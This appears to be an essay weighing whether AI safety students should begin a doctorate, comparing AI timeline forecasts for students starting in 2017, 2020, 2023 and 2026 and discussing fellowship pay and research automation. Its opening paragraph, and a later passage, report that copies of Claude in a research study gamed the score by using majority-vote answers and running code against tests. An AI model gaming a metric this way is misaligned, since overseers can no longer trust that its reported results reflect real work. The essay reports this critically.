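Claude also cheated. On mathematics problems, one copy found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, another ran the code against some tests and read off the result. The researchers disqualified these entries. In a technical account of the study, Anthropic argued that designing metrics that an AI can optimize without overfitting is becoming the hardest part of such research.

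Small changes in the setup made a large difference. When the nine copies of Claude weren't given different starting suggestions, they all soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also held them back. When Claude could choose its own steps, it tended to run tests that needed few resources before committing to ones that needed more.

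The study is an impressive example of what a short fellowship can produce. It has a clear question, a baseline, tests on new data and a published negative result. Its designers had a head start, though, because they took their problem and measure from Burns and colleagues. The experiment cost $18,000, slightly more than one fellow's monthly research budget, so a well-funded doctoral student could have afforded most of it. Only the test on Claude Sonnet 4 needed Anthropic's own systems.

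### Models, computing power and pay

Access to the best models was a good reason for Burns to join a company, but it is a weaker reason to take the Anthropic fellowship. According to Anthropic's job description, fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. They generally do not get access to the company's unreleased models, though they may get close advice from people who know those models.

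Computing power explains more. A computing budget of $15,000 a month comes to $60,000 over the four-month fellowship, six times the Open Phil AI Fellowship's yearly allowance for research costs. OpenAI's grants for students showed that a university with enough money could offer as much.

An Anthropic fellow paid $3,850 a week earns about $65,000 in seventeen weeks, more than a doctoral student on $40,000 a year receives in a year and a half. A fellow who is then hired could move to one of the alignment posts that Anthropic advertised at $350,000 or more. Because the pay is a strong incentive in itself, the number of people who choose this path over graduate school is, as with MATS, very weak evidence of what they believe about timelines.

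Anthropic still recruits people with doctorates when it wants specialist knowledge. In October 2026 it opened two other four-month fellowships to improve Claude's reasoning in academic subjects. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* gives the pay as $100,000 to $167,000, roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times what a safety fellow earns in the same period. The science and engineering fellowship requires a doctorate and several years of experience, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. The other, for subjects such as philosophy, economics and law, also accepts people who are still completing a doctorate or have equivalent research experience.

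These fellowships are good evidence that academic training is valuable to an AI company now, but much weaker evidence that someone should begin a doctorate, because Anthropic is hiring people who started theirs years ago. A student who enrols in 2027 would have to guess what the company will still need from a human expert in 2033.

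## Forecasts compared with doctorates begun in 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2026

Earlier students had to make the same kind of guess, and those who started in 2017 or 2020 can now check it. A five-year doctorate begun in 2017 ended in 2022, and one begun in 2020 ended in 2025. Students who started in 2023 should finish in 2028, and those who started in 2026 should finish in 2031. (The American median of 5.7 years would add several months to each date.)

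Whether it was reasonable to advise students against a doctorate depends on the forecasts available when they enrolled, not on whether AI arrived before they graduated.

### Students who started in 2017

The most relevant forecast in 2017 came from a survey of machine learning researchers the year before. In a later comparison of forecasts, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give its median as 2061. The researchers were predicting when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives 2066, apparently because it rounds 45 years up to 50.)

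If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 2061 implies about a 7% chance during a five-year doctorate. The survey Ord used in 2014, with a median of 2040 for a lower standard, implies about 14%. Open Philanthropy's minimum forecast from 2016 implies about 3%.

AI did not advance fast enough to disrupt five-year doctorates begun in 2017. By 2022, programs could write fluent text or produce pictures from a description, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, just after those doctorates would have ended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* said that systems such as GPT-3 were not yet a major threat to humanity because they could not, for example, carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies.

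The forecasts gave people little reason to skip a doctorate in 2017, and those who began one then had no reason to regret it given the outcome. But that outcome did not refute Cotton-Barratt's warning from the same year, because he was describing what to do if AI came within ten years, a period that ends in 2027.

### Students who started in 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a report known as "Bio Anchors". She estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system, based on estimates of how much the human brain performs, and projected when somebody could afford it, given trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending. Her median was about 2050. According to Hadshar's comparison, the report gave an 8% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2030, so the chance by 2025 was perhaps 4%. Two surveys from 2018 and 2019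 had medians of 2068 and 2060 for human-level machine intelligence.

In 2022, when students who had begun doctorates in 2020 were about halfway through, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her top-ranked reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had previously pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including most scientific research. She now thought automating most machine learning work would suffice, because AI that sped up AI research tenfold could do ten years' work in one. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, and models had kept improving with size for two more years.

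A third-year student who read this had some reason to worry but little reason to leave. If Cotra's 15% were spread evenly up to 2030, there was about a 6% chance that AI would arrive before the student finished in 2025. She also mentioned 10% by about 2026. Readers pointed out that this left only 5% for the next four years, and she agreed that the 10% looked a bit high.

By 2025 AI was far more capable, though not transformative. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (METR later found an error that had inflated recent models' results by up to 20%.)

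AI progress in 2025 was slower than Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with actual results and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%.

These two groups do not show that people with short timelines were wrong. A forecaster who gave AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2025 and one who gave it a 20% chance both expected the student to graduate first. Its absence in 2025 favours the first forecaster over the second by a likelihood ratio of only 95 to 80.

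Later evidence counts against the long forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's main assumptions held up very well but that her original date no longer seems plausible. It puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Someone who began a doctorate in 2020 could therefore have made a sensible decision using a forecast that was decades too late.

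### Students who started in 2023

By early 2023 the forecasts disagreed so much that a student's decision about a doctorate could depend on which forecaster they trusted. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed several forecasts that January. The median was 2052 for the Bio Anchors model, 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety, and later than 2100 for a model based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken.

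The gap was even wider for the years that mattered to a student. Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that by 2030 a system would pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person. The Forecasting Research Institute's four-month tournament in 2022 included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. Experts in the tournament gave 3%, and the five of them who specialised in the subject gave 9%.

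Samotsvety's forecast implied a roughly one-in-five chance that AGI would arrive before someone starting a doctorate in autumn 2023 finished it, while the superforecasters' implied a chance below 1%. Given that disagreement, an adviser in 2023 could reasonably have warned a student about short timelines or dismissed the worry.

Some of this disagreement came from differing definitions. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined in the survey as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. They gave only a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by the same date, because that question required world output to rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The second forecast is of little use to a student worried about losing a research career to AI, since AI could take over research well before the economy grew that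 fast.

### How one Metaculus forecast moved

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* used a Metaculus median of July 2027 to calculate that a six-year delay would leave 45% of a career's value. Lawsen, its author, did not say which Metaculus question he meant, but the date suggests the one about "weakly general" AI. The median for a harder AGI question was 2040 in October 2022. It was still about ten years away in March 2023, when *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) recorded both forecasts. Only the weaker question could plausibly have had a median of July 2027 between those dates.

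Metaculus has changed the title of this question since opening it in January 2020, but apparently not the criteria. The original asked about "the first Artificial General Intelligence system". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy under the later title, has the same four criteria in the same words, so one forecast can be followed for more than six years. The starting figure below comes from the news site The Decoder, which reported that a later median forecast of January 2026 was about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020.

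| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | 31 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 years |
| Early 2023 | July 2027 | 4½ years |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | a little over 2 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1 year 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 2 years 1 month |

Between Lawsen's figure and July 2026, the median forecast moved 13 months later, but the time remaining still fell by slightly more than half. In March 2023, the forecast date for AI was a little over two years away, as it was in July 2026. A student who chose in January 2023 would therefore have seen a very different deadline from one who chose in March, although neither had yet begun the degree.

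The question requires a single system to pass all four tests after training on fewer than ten copies of the mathematics exam. A company has little reason to build or test a system under those rules. One of Leong's readers explained that people were forecasting these criteria rather than weak AGI in any broader sense. The 13-month slip therefore does not mean that AI progress was 13 months slower than people expected.

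Evidence available in 2023 also suggested that students should not rely heavily on Metaculus for this. Another reader collected its Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a forecast's probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community's forecasts scored 0.240 six months before the answer was known and 0.254 a year before, about the same as always saying 50%. These figures come from only 21 and 13 questions, respectively. Metaculus's own weighted combination of the same users' forecasts did much better, scoring 0.119 and 0.107, but the medians in the table appear to be the community's.

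### Students who started in 2026

For people starting a doctorate in 2026, forecasts range from their second year to the middle of the century, partly because the forecasts cover different events. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) predicted when an automated coder would arrive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target for an automated AI researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a much more demanding kind of AGI.

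| Source | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers | mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland, April | The same | mid-2030 (median) |
| OpenAI, September | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus, July | "General AI", under its harder question | October 2032 (median) |
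| Forecasting Research Institute, spring | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert, if it arrives before 2100) |

OpenAI's date is a goal, so it doesn't imply that the company thinks success by then is more likely than not. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40%.

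The earliest and latest dates in the table could both be right. Companies might automate programming in 2028 and still need people in a few other professions in 2050. The most relevant milestone for a student of AI safety comes between these two, when AI can choose and carry out research as well as the student could after graduating.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, forecasts something close to this, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group calls such an AI a superhuman AI researcher. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines that month as only slightly shorter than before. They also warned that their older method, which extrapolated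 METR's measurements, had a serious weakness, because nobody knew what length of task would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would.

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Someone who checked the group's latest forecast and enrolled that September would have seen its timelines shorten by one to three years before the end of the first term.

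The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later.

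There are good reasons not to treat 2027 as settled:

- METR's estimate has a wide range, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says these included the analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders cannot check how long the acceleration is likely to last.
- Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while urging companies to pause or slow down.
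- Mowshowitz agrees that a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 but thinks the chance is somewhat below 50%.

The writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can mark, while real research is messy. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. The length of the real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

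Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable detail, whereas METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone. Both could be right if the companies differ, or if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks but cannot complete long ones. In the second case, people would still have plenty to do, even in laboratories where AI had doubled the pace of research.

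### If AI does the research

The original worry was that students would finish too late to influence transformative AI. By 2026, people also worried that AI would be doing the work students had trained for. This could happen well before anything like a catastrophe or an industrial revolution, and it would affect even students who graduated on time.

The evidence so far suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The results were similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model. Two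 papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already approached the questions in their own way. Companies have also released stronger models since.

The Anthropic fellows' study in April had a more impressive result, with copies of Claude far outperforming two people at getting a weak model to train a strong one. But people had chosen the problem and the score that Claude was trying to raise, and Claude sometimes raised the score by cheating. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce a paper that satisfied experts, and they had no simple score to measure their progress.

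Mathematics is the clearest case of what AI can do when a computer can check the answer. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. They had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is hard to argue that AI can only do routine research. But it wouldn't show that AI can do most safety research, where people often disagree about what would count as a solution. The theoretical and formal work that seems best suited to universities may be more exposed to automation than the rest, because proofs are easier to check.

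The April forecasts and the Kirgis experiment complicate the advice to skip a doctorate and take an engineering job, because both suggest that AI will replace engineers before it replaces the people who choose the research questions. If so, someone who takes the engineering job may start sooner but also have their skills replaced sooner. A doctorate that develops research taste could hold its value for longer, but a student who spends five years mostly implementing other people's ideas would start later and still have the skills that AI replaces first.

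### Graduating first is not enough

A student can finish a doctorate before AI takes over research and still have too little time to use the training. If AI ends useful human research *T* years after a student starts a five-year doctorate, and a year of doctoral research is worth half a year of direct work, the degree must make each later year (*T* − 2.5)/(*T* − 5) times as valuable to break even with direct work. The table below gives this break-even multiplier for three possible dates for the end of useful human research, assuming that every doctorate starts in October.

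| Start of doctorate | AI takes over at the end of 2027 | October 2032 | October 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | not finished | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | not finished | 3.5 | 1.1 |

These calculations use known dates, while the earlier ones averaged over many possible dates. They also assume that human research loses all its value at once, which is harsher than most people expect.

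A good decision to start a doctorate could still turn out badly. A student who began in 2020 had a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 8%, and they graduated before it arrived. If AI takes over research at the end of 2027, that student will have had two and a quarter years to use the degree. It would need to have more than doubled the value of their work for the doctorate to have been worthwhile. Someone who started in 2017 would have had three more years and needed a gain of about 50%.

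The 2023 and 2026 starters can still respond to new evidence by leaving or changing topic. If AI Futures' November forecast is right, a 2023 starter would probably not finish before the superhuman researcher arrived. But they would have only about two years left, so staying would risk less time than enrolling in 2026. For the 2026 starter, even if AI arrived in October 2032, that would be only a year after graduation, so most of the value would have to come from research done during the degree.
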